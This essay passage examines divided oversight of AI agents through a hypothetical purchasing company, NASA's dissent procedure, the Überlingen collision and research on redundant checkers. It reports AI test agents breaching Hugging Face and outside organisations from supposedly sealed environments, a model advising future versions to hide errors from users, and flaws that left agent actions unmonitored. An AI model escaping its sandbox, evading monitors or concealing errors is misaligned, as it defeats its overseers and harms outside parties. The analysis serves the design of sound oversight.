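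Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a similar division of monitoring by risk. They report that Anthropic cut the extra computation required by one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more thorough one only on what the light check flagged. This saves computation rather than human attention, but a more thorough automatic check could also settle some disputes before a person sees them.

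### Easy to stop, harder to resume

The company can also use an asymmetric rule, under which either chain may halt an action but both must consent before it resumes. This initially blocks as many bad actions as the rule that either chain may stop an action, and it prevents one chain from ending a hold that the other still has reason to keep.

Requiring both chains' consent to resume a stopped action matters even when only one of them objected. If the inspector places a hold on an order on Friday and is satisfied by Tuesday, operations still has to confirm that it wants the order, because it may have bought seals elsewhere on Monday. If operations stops all payments to a supplier whose bank details have changed and wants to restart them after a phone call, the inspector can ask whether it called a number it already had or the one in the supplier's email.

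However, one chain can keep a good action on hold indefinitely by withholding its consent. In the large system, the chains together place about 984 holds a day, nearly all of them on good actions. At that rate, about 82 actions are waiting at any moment if the average hold lasts two hours, and almost 6,900 if it lasts a week.

A reversible hold reduces the harm caused by delaying an action. The bank can keep the payment ready, with the amount and account fixed, so that it goes out within minutes of being released. Or the company can pay the money into an escrow account, where a neutral party holds it until both chains agree. The supplier can then see that the money exists and may be willing to ship the seals, while the company can still get the money back.

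Some holds cannot be fully reversed. An early-payment discount may expire, or the supplier may sell the seals to someone else. Each hold should therefore include the time when waiting will start to do harm, so the company can set a decision deadline before then.

### Deadlines and silence

A deadline needs a default outcome in case nobody has decided by then. If the default is to pay, operations gains by answering the inspector's questions slowly. If the default is to cancel, the inspector can block the payment by not replying.

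The default for unsettled disputes may also determine which of the three rules the company follows in practice. Suppose a third party is responsible for settling disputes but has no time to read any of them. If disputed actions go ahead at the deadline, the results are the same as when both chains must agree to stop an action, and 1.9 bad actions get through each day. If disputed actions stay on hold, the results are the same as when either chain may stop an action. If the third party correctly settles half of the disputes and the rest go ahead, about one bad action gets through each day.

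For the pump seals, an unanswered dispute could instead move up a level while the hold stays in place. If the head of operations and the inspector have not agreed by ten on Monday, the dispute goes to a director whom the board has authorised to settle such cases. If the director doesn't answer by four, the company cancels the payment and operations has to submit it again with more evidence. The last step still needs a default, but few disputes should reach it.

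OpenAI changed its defaults after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

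Under the new procedure described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have changed the decision in June only if the staff had been unsure, because a team that is confident but wrong can still let a test continue.

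OpenAI's report makes staff responsible for pausing the work when problems are unresolved, whereas CyberScoop reported that the pause would be automatic. At the time of its report, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests when nobody answers a page, so an unanswered alert could leave a test running.

### When waiting does the damage

Stopping by default works for a laboratory test, which can usually resume the next day, but it can be dangerous for a physical process. Suppose another of the pump-seal company's agents controls a furnace and tries to open a cooling valve because the temperature is rising. If either chain can stop the agent on its own, and each has the error rates from the example, the chains will wrongly block the valve about one time in ten. If both must agree to stop it, they will wrongly block the valve about one time in 400.

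| | Payment to a supplier | Opening the cooling valve |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | Either chain | Both chains together |
| Who can let it resume | Both chains together | Either chain |
| Time limit | One working day | A few seconds |
| If nobody answers | The hold stays and the dispute moves up | The valve opens |
| How to limit a mistake | Keep the money ready or in escrow | Limit how far the valve can open, and review it afterwards |

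The valve needs a limit because requiring both chains to agree would let through 19% of harmful openings, such as one that sends cold water onto hot metal too quickly. The safest default is the state the furnace can stay in longest without damage, and engineers have to identify it before a dispute arises.

Some payments resemble the cooling valve. Holding the fire-insurance premium past its deadline may cost more than paying a wrong amount that the insurer would refund. The company should therefore choose the rule by what delay would do in each case, rather than set one rule for a category as broad as "payments". Stopping software at the wrong moment can also cause harm. An agent that is moving records between databases may have to finish or undo the current batch before it stops, so that no record is lost or duplicated.

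### NASA's two chains after Columbia

NASA has a detailed procedure for disputes between people who run projects and people who check them. It grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003 with seven astronauts on board.

The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. According to the recommendation's text, published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly. The board also demanded that the authority have no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to NASA's account of the accident.

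According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard centre (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), the agency first planned to give selected experts special warrants, following the navy's submarine safety programme. It later moved to a system closer to Goddard's own, in which engineering and safety staff work within projects but have separate funding and reporting lines. NASA also extended technical authority from the shuttle to all its programmes.

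NASA's *NID 7120 148*, a set of requirements for spaceflight projects, describes two chains that begin with the Administrator, the head of the agency. Programmatic authority runs down to the project manager, who is responsible for safety as well as cost and schedule. Technical authority runs through the chief engineer, the chief of safety or the chief medical officer to specialists working on the projects. The chains aren't completely separate, because the project manager has to agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority.

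The requirements combine two rules. Any decision to accept a remaining risk to safety or the mission needs the formal agreement of the technical authorities concerned, who can withhold it. If the risk is to people, those who will take it must also consent. But when a project manager and a technical authority disagree about a proposed action, the manager may "proceed at risk" while they seek a resolution, provided those at the next level of both chains know. This probably means that the manager may keep building during a dispute but cannot alone accept the final danger to a crew.

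A person who thinks a decision is wrong can accept it, disagree but support it, or raise what NASA calls a formal dissent. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, the likely effects, and their recommendations.
2. They send it to the next level of each chain involved and notify the level above that.
3. If the dispute is between the chains, managers at that level try to resolve it jointly. If they cannot, it moves up again, as far as the Administrator.
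4. Management records the decision and gives it to the dissenter, who can appeal to the next level, again as far as the Administrator.

In urgent cases, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. The head of a NASA centre can also request a faster hearing. NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020) requires a manager who overrules someone to explain the decision to the person who raised the issue and to those above them.

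The joint document would help the pump-seal company even with a deadline half an hour away. The head of operations and the inspector agree that the order has only one quote and that the mail server has no record of the missing message, but they disagree about whether that matters for a fairly priced order. A director could read this in two minutes and ask someone to phone the supplier. Notifying a second level also makes it harder for an immediate superior to suppress the dispute.

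NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explain an older version of the requirements, under which technical authorities had to settle differences among themselves before giving a project manager a binding instruction. Likewise, if the pump-seal company's audit committee uses several checkers, they should give operations a single verdict.

NASA's procedure calls for timely decisions but sets no deadline in hours or days. Hyde and colleagues describe what can go wrong when people disagree but don't use the procedure. Most often, a programme has accepted a risk, opponents still strongly disagree, and nobody files a formal dissent to force a resolution. In other cases, the mere threat of a dissent delays a decision.

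A dispute in 2024 tested NASA's approach. Five thrusters on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and engineers and managers argued over whether the astronauts could safely return in it. NASA brought the spacecraft back empty, and they came home in a SpaceX vehicle in March 2025.

NASA released an investigation of the flight in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some interviewees felt NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others saw the optimistic presentations from Boeing and the programme as lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Whatever the written rules required, the burden of proof had in practice moved to those who wanted to stop.

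It was also unclear who would decide, and when. Staff felt they had to attend every meeting in case it settled how the crew would return. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel said promptly declaring a mishap would have made the lines of authority much clearer. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, blamed leaders up to and including the then Administrator for not intervening. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), he also said advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds".

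The people interviewed were looking back on a bitter argument, and Isaacman was judging his predecessors. The cautious side also won, so the case does not show that the procedure allowed a dangerous decision. But it suggests that a company should not rely on someone to declare a dispute. The pump-seal company's approval system could open a formal dispute whenever a hold reaches its deadline, name the director who must decide, and send them the joint document.

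## How divided oversight fails

Two reporting chains can both follow their rules and still produce a worse result than either would have alone. The table lists six ways this can happen and the reasons to expect each one among AI agents.

| Failure | In the purchasing system | Grounds for expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite orders | Two agents correct the same mistake in ways that clash | Inference from aviation |
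| Deadlock | Each chain waits for the other | Inference, with a near parallel in a commercial agent system |
| Choosing the approver | A doubtful order goes to whichever chain will pass it | Arithmetic, and tests of what agents' permissions allow |
| Relying on the other chain | Each chain looks less carefully because the other also looks | Experiments on people, and early tests of language models with mixed results |
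| Dismissed alarms | The director who settles disputes waves them through | Measurements of people who review AI agents |
| Takeover | The checking agent comes to depend on operations | Human institutions, and related effects in tests of agents |

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging near Lake Constance at about 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. The two units coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

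Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the recordings. The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds left | Passenger jet | Cargo jet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew starts down, and TCAS calls "climb" | TCAS calls "descend", and the crew obeys |
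| 33 | A copilot points out that TCAS says to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died, 69 of them on the passenger jet.

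The collision happened because the two crews followed different chains, and either chain alone would probably have prevented it. The passenger jet had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the cargo jet would have passed roughly that far above it if the cargo crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended.

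The passenger jet's crew had good reason to be unsure. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manufacturers' instructions based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The TCAS Pilot's Guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that the controller's instructions took priority. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) notes that American rules already directed pilots to follow TCAS, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules did not address the question.

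Authority was also unclear inside the cockpit. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as commander, but the aviation ministry's documents named the instructor in the right seat. The copilot who twice pointed out the TCAS advice had no official role on the flight.

An almost identical near miss had happened over Japan 17 months earlier. A trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, and two airliners with 677 people on board missed each other by about 35 feet, by Albright's account. Eleven days after the Überlingen collision, Japan published its report on the near miss and asked ICAO to give TCAS priority. BFU asked for the same, and in November 2003 ICAO amended its rules so that a TCAS instruction to climb or descend takes precedence over the controller's.

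The BFU reasoned that TCAS makes sense only if every crew in the world follows it, so the rules can permit only one procedure (reproduced on a pilots' forum in *Investigation Report May 2004*). A crew that stops to consult the controller may use up the time it needs to avoid a collision. The drawback is that a crew must follow TCAS even when the controller knows better.

Writing the rule down did not end the problem. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a news summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on the same forum. Everyone bound by a precedence rule therefore has to know it and practise it, including whoever gives the overridden order, because a controller who does not know that TCAS has intervened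 will keep repeating the instruction.

This could happen on a small scale at the pump-seal company. Suppose a supplier accidentally sends the same invoice twice. The orchestrator tells the buying agent to reject the second copy so that the company pays the first. The inspector doesn't know this and blocks the first copy at the bank so that the company pays the second. Either action alone would have fixed the mistake, but together they leave the supplier unpaid.

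The company could prevent this with a rule that the inspector's correction stands once the inspector has opened a case, provided the orchestrator, both agents and the bank's approval system all apply it. The company would have to test the rule again whenever it adds an agent or changes a model, and operations would have to wait for the inspector even when its own correction was better. The company should also record contradictory orders that did no harm, because they are warnings, as the Japanese near miss was.

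Applying this to AI agents is an inference. Tests such as Muses-Bench measure whether one model picks the right principal, not what happens when two agents pick different ones.

### Each chain waits for the other

A deadlock stops work even though nobody has given conflicting orders. Suppose the inspector will not release payment for the pump seals until the supplier provides a delivery note, but the supplier will not ship the seals and write the note until it is paid. More time will not help, because each is waiting for the other. The log still shows plenty of activity, because the buying agent asks for the note every morning.

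A deadline eventually ends a deadlock, but the method software engineers use for programs that block one another is faster. Each hold includes a record of what would release it and who can provide that. A small program follows these records from one hold to the next. If they lead back to the first hold, the program can send the dispute to the director at once, and the director can end the deadlock by, for example, paying half in advance.

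This works only if the entries are specific, since "pending review" gives the program nothing to follow. The director also has to accept a risk that neither chain was willing to take, and will sometimes lose the advance.

The nearest case among AI agents comes from the commercial data-analysis system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues studied. In some sessions, the agents kept working through many rounds of rejection and revision, but the matter stayed unsettled. At NASA, the threat of a formal dissent alone has also delayed decisions.

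### Asking whoever will say yes

When a company accepts approval from either chain, operations can choose which one to ask. If the orchestrator can turn to the second chain after the first refuses, a bad order is stopped only when both refuse, even if the company believes that one refusal is enough. If each chain approves 10% of bad orders and their mistakes are unrelated, a bad order gets approved 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.

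Resubmitting a rejected order to the same checker can also get it approved. If a checker wrongly approves 10% of bad orders and its errors are independent from one reading to the next, submitting a bad order five times has a 41% chance of producing at least one approval. If the checker gives the same answer every time, the chance stays at 10%.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A manager may prefer the chain that replies sooner, and an orchestrator tuned to finish orders quickly may learn to do the same. That chain may be faster simply because it reads less of what it is sent.

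The case for expecting this failure rests mostly on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues showed in tests of coding agents that closing one route can leave another open, but they counted what the agent could do and did not record whether it looked for the most lenient approver.

As a remedy, the company could give each order one number and record it in a register that both chains share. A refusal by either chain would then bind both until the chain that refused withdraws it, and a resubmission would have to state what has changed. However, either chain could then block good orders by mistake, and the second checker may become careless after seeing what the first decided.

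### Each chain relies on the other

Overlap can blur who is responsible for a loss. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses the example of two factories on a river where the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, both are responsible, which the paper calls diffusion of responsibility. Likewise, if either chain can stop a payment, a bad one goes out only if both pass it, so both are responsible. If both chains must object to stop a payment, each can argue after a loss that its objection alone would have made no difference.

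Several experiments in Berlin tested whether people check less when they share the responsibility. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants, nearly all students, play operators in a chemical plant. An automatic system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings while working on two other tasks. Some believed they were solely responsible, while others believed that a partner at the next desk was verifying the same diagnoses and that only the joint result would count.

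People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who worked in pairs checked an average of 85 each. Between them, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Two people who were as diligent as the solo participants and chose their checks independently would have covered about 137. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the second person.

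That experiment measured effort rather than missed faults, because the automatic system never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures to the task. Participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person.

The pump-seal company's figures show how a second checker can add nothing. One checker working alone would catch 90% of faulty invoices. If two checkers each have a detection rate 25% lower, at 67.5%, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.325² = 89.4%, so the company pays for a second check and catches slightly fewer faulty invoices.

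The 2018 experiments also suggest a remedy. When participants expected feedback on their own results, they performed about as well as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than a single person did.

### Sagan's guards and Landau's airliner

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to add guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. A shared weakness can defeat all the guards at once, for instance if one of them works for the attackers. Guards may shirk because others are on duty. An organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks.

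His model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of *n* guards has effectiveness *e*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that the outcome depends on how one subtracts the effectiveness lost with each new guard. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's alternatives. In both alternatives, each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level.

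| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

Bunn considered a percentage decline more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently do not think six guards are useless. More guards can also make each one braver. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. Bunn pointed out that there was no public data on the real curve, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks.

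*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons. A simulation can show that its assumptions would make a system backfire, but evidence that those assumptions are true would have to come from studying real guards.

A second guard helps even under Sagan's numbers. His argument is more worrying for a company that keeps adding checkers, or that becomes less careful because it has two. If the chains' misses are as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, a second checker cuts the share of faults that get through from 10% to about 5%. That gain would disappear if operations became careless enough to produce twice as many faulty orders.

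The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in a 1969 article. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite rudder trouble because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints a passage in which Landau argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. The opposing tradition goes back at least to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that democratic government depends on clear lines of command, as *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts.

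The rudder on Landau's airliner works just as well when the aircraft has other ways to steer, but one of Sagan's guards may do a worse job when there are other guards. Ting (2003) observed in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work on overlapping agencies had taken their behaviour as given. In Ting's model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want something different from the principal who set them up. The value of overlap therefore depends on what the second checker knows about the first and what it has to gain from working hard.

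### When a second look helps

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found little sign of shirking. Participants searched 320 blurred images, modelled on breast X-rays, for a rare letter. In the first experiment, two people examined the same images in turn, without seeing each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, somewhat more than the roughly 64% expected from two people searching independently at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

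In the second experiment, second searchers saw scripted marks from a reliable first searcher. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people who went first. But they were not significantly quicker or less successful than people working alone, and pairs still found about two-thirds of the targets that the script left unmarked. Earlier studies in which people had several jobs at once found a much larger drop in the second position, so a busy reviewer may be more tempted to trust the first verdict.

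The first checker can also be a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. For half of them, a robot had apparently inspected the boards first and marked about 95% of the defects. This group found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot missed, compared with 4.2 for people who worked alone. They still moved over almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high. A similar drop in detection by a human reviewer of AI systems would not show up in a log of which records the reviewer opened.

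For AI agents, the evidence so far is mixed. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a measurable bystander effect in language models that expected other agents to take part but exchanged no messages with them. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) treats diffusion of responsibility as a source of misalignment in teams whose members each had alignment training, and concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it. In Arslan's supply chain, however, sharing the duty to raise alarms did no more harm with six companies than with one.

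Giving one chain sole authority would remove the confusion about responsibility, but it would also remove the second look that Landau valued. The pump-seal company can keep both chains and have each write its verdict before it sees the other's. If the first chain refuses, the shared register can withhold that refusal until the second chain has written its verdict. The company can also plant invoices and score each checker on them separately, which can replace the individual feedback that worked in Berlin. Under this arrangement, the company pays for two full checks and has more false alarms to sort out.

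The checking agent's prompt can leave out any mention of a second checker, an option no human team has. But two checkers that never learn of each other can issue conflicting corrections, as with the duplicate invoice. The system should therefore tell each checker about the other after both have given their verdicts and before anyone acts on them.

### Alarms that are nearly always false

The director who settles disputes between the chains may stop reading the disputes carefully. In the large system with 10,000 actions a day, only about one dispute in 530 concerned a bad action. A director who settles 100 disputes a day would see a bad action about once a week, and could easily conclude that the chains are too cautious.

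Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Cymek describes one countermeasure, in which airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch.

The company could do the same with disputes. Adding five planted faults to every 100 disputes would raise the share that deserve a refusal from about one in 530 to about one in 20, while adding 5% to the reading. The system must reveal each planted case as soon as the director has decided, or operations may cancel a contract over an invented fault. If the planted cases look artificial, the director will learn to recognise them rather than real faults.

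Researchers have already measured this failure in people who review AI agents. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. OpenAI staff let a test continue weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but they had looked into the alert, so their mistake may have had nothing to do with fatigue.

One failure of multi-agent systems that Reid and colleagues list is oversight that becomes saturated before humans can intervene. Handing the disputes to an AI arbiter would remove the fatigue, but possibly not the habit of approving. If engineers tune the arbiter on past disputes and score it by how often it is right, it may learn to approve everything. To prevent this, they would have to give missed faults much more weight, and the arbiter would then stop more good payments.

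### One chain absorbs the other

The night shift in Zurich shows how a second controller's check can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The BFU found that the air navigation company's management had for years let one controller rest while the other worked when traffic was light. On the night of the collision, the second controller was resting, so nobody was there to notice what the working controller had missed.

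Financial pressure can also weaken a checker. Bunn warned that nuclear plants told to add guards quickly might make existing guards work longer hours, relax background checks, or hold down pay to protect profits. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that all three were happening at some American plants.

At the pump-seal company, the operations department might gradually take over the audit committee's oversight. The committee's only purchasing specialist leaves, and operations lends it an analyst. A few months later, the company moves the payment records to the operations department's server to save a licence fee. The next budget pays for the checking agent to read only half the orders. Each step has a sensible reason, and the organisation chart still shows two reporting chains.

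An AI checker can also lose its independence through what it reads. The agents' conclusions swayed Arslan's auditors, and a vice president's accusation swayed some of Ma and colleagues' reviewing agents. Those effects appeared within single runs, so the idea of a gradual takeover over months is an inference from human organisations. Influence can also run the other way, as when Soviet commissars became responsible for the battles they were supposed to supervise from outside.

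Separate staff, servers and budgets protect auditors, but they cost more, and an auditor who never works with operations may stop understanding the business. The audit committee can rotate people between auditing and operations, as long as nobody audits orders they placed themselves.

The committee also needs a way to notice if the checking agent slowly gets worse. Suppose the committee plants 100 faulty invoices each quarter, and the agent catches 90, then 86, 81 and 75. Chance could explain any single step, since results from samples this size often differ by four or five, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from 90 to 75. The committee should therefore compare each result with the first one rather than with the previous quarter's.

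## Oversight chains that end outside the company

Suppose the pump-seal supplier has its own AI agents. It has 200 seals in stock, and its selling agent sells the same 200 to three customers within an hour. Each customer's checking agent sees a proper order, a fair price and a matching invoice. Only someone who can read all three orders would notice that the same seals were sold three times, and no customer's audit committee can demand the other customers' records.

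Disputes inside the pump-seal company can always go up to its board, but nobody in that company or its supplier has authority over both. In a dispute between the two, each side depends on an outsider to see what happened at both companies, stop the other side's agents or decide who is right.

### One organisation, several, or none

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least common governance that binds all the agents in them. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents work over public infrastructure with no central authority. The table applies the tiers to purchasing.

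| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The company's own buying, payment and checking agents | A marketplace where suppliers' agents sell under the operator's rules | The buying agent finds an unknown seller on the internet |
| Who can see | The audit committee, everything | Each member, its own records; the operator, whatever passes through the marketplace | Each side, its own records and the messages between them |
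| Who can stop an agent | Either of the company's chains | Each member, its own agents; the operator can suspend a member | Each side, its own agents; sometimes a bank or hosting firm |
| Who settles disputes | The board | The operator, or an arbitrator whom the rules name | A court, if the company can find out who the seller is |

The entries are illustrative, but they follow Reid and colleagues' main point that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the tier. In the second tier, each organisation loses the power to act alone on the whole system, and the members' interests diverge. In the third, failures can spread through populations of agents, and any governance comes from several bodies.

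The marketplace operator could catch the triple sale by comparing the number of seals sold with the number in stock. But if the operator earns a commission on every sale, it has a reason not to check. The members could appoint an auditor whom the operator cannot dismiss and let the auditor read everyone's orders. They would then have to trust the auditor not to reveal their prices to competitors.

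The company can put a hold on its own payment in all three tiers, because it needs nobody else's consent. A hold does not make the seller ship the goods or return money already paid. The company could therefore let its buying agent place small orders anywhere, but restrict large ones to marketplaces with an arbitrator.

One company can operate in several tiers at once. The pump-seal company's payment agent may stay in the first tier while its buying agent trades in the second. Both may run on a model from an AI developer whose own oversight the company cannot inspect.

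### Why a developer's own checks may not be enough

An AI developer governs all the agents that work inside it, so it belongs to the first tier. It could in principle give its checkers a separate reporting line that ends at its board. But its mistakes can also harm people outside the company, who have no seat on the board.

A developer that builds its AI monitors from its own models also risks shared-cause misses. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published a finding that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This is a reason to have someone outside the developer test a monitor from the same line of models, although it does not show that any monitor followed such advice.

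METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tested the monitoring of internal agents at two developers. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its publications. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

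OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had been expanding the monitoring system during the test, so the findings describe the system as it stood by 21 July. Neither exercise included an in-house team with the same task and the same three weeks. The results therefore show that outsiders can find faults a developer has left in place, but they don't show that an in-house team would have missed them.

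Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why it is too late for outsiders to test a model's final version shortly before its release, as they had mostly done. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every use of it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

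### The breach at Hugging Face

The timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face combines Axios' reporting, OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and METR's publication date.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed or acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool and staff on call | The tool raised an alert, and the staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | They attacked Hugging Face |
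| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | They published their investigation |

Two weeks passed between the alert and the attack, and the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An outside evaluator who received the same alerts in June could have questioned the decision to continue. The evaluator might also have agreed with that decision, since OpenAI's staff had looked into the alert before dismissing it.

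METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day before the alert. This kind of evaluation doesn't let the evaluator see the test networks inside the company. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

The investigation afterwards was short. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood first got two days on site at OpenAI, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days among the three. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results often lacked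 key details or were wrong or overconfident. An outside investigation can therefore be independent of the developer and still depend heavily on AI checkers.

### Who checks that a test is sealed

Anthropic had a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that its Claude models got online during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection, and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and put the number of organisations at three. METR has since begun investigating this incident too.

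The account in Tom's Guide does not identify who had to verify the isolation. When several organisations run a test together, the one that supplies the model and the one that built the environment may each assume that the other has checked the connections. They can prevent this by naming one party in the contract to confirm that the environment is sealed, and another to try to reach the internet from it before the model goes in. If the second party succeeds, the test does not start. This precaution is an inference from how shared responsibility fails among human checkers, not a finding about what went wrong at Anthropic.

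### The promises of September 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that people with access close to an employee's can watch a model develop during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should fund them.

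More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed answers the same day, in an open letter from a group of evaluators, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
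2. Each developer admits several evaluators with different expertise, who may publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from the views of the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, methods and terms of access. The company may only redact for a limited time and on specified grounds, such as security or intellectual property.
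4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
5. They get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The direct line to the board serves the same purpose as the functional line of internal audit.

### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for AI safety evaluation. Anthropic said it does this because the work is urgent, and the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

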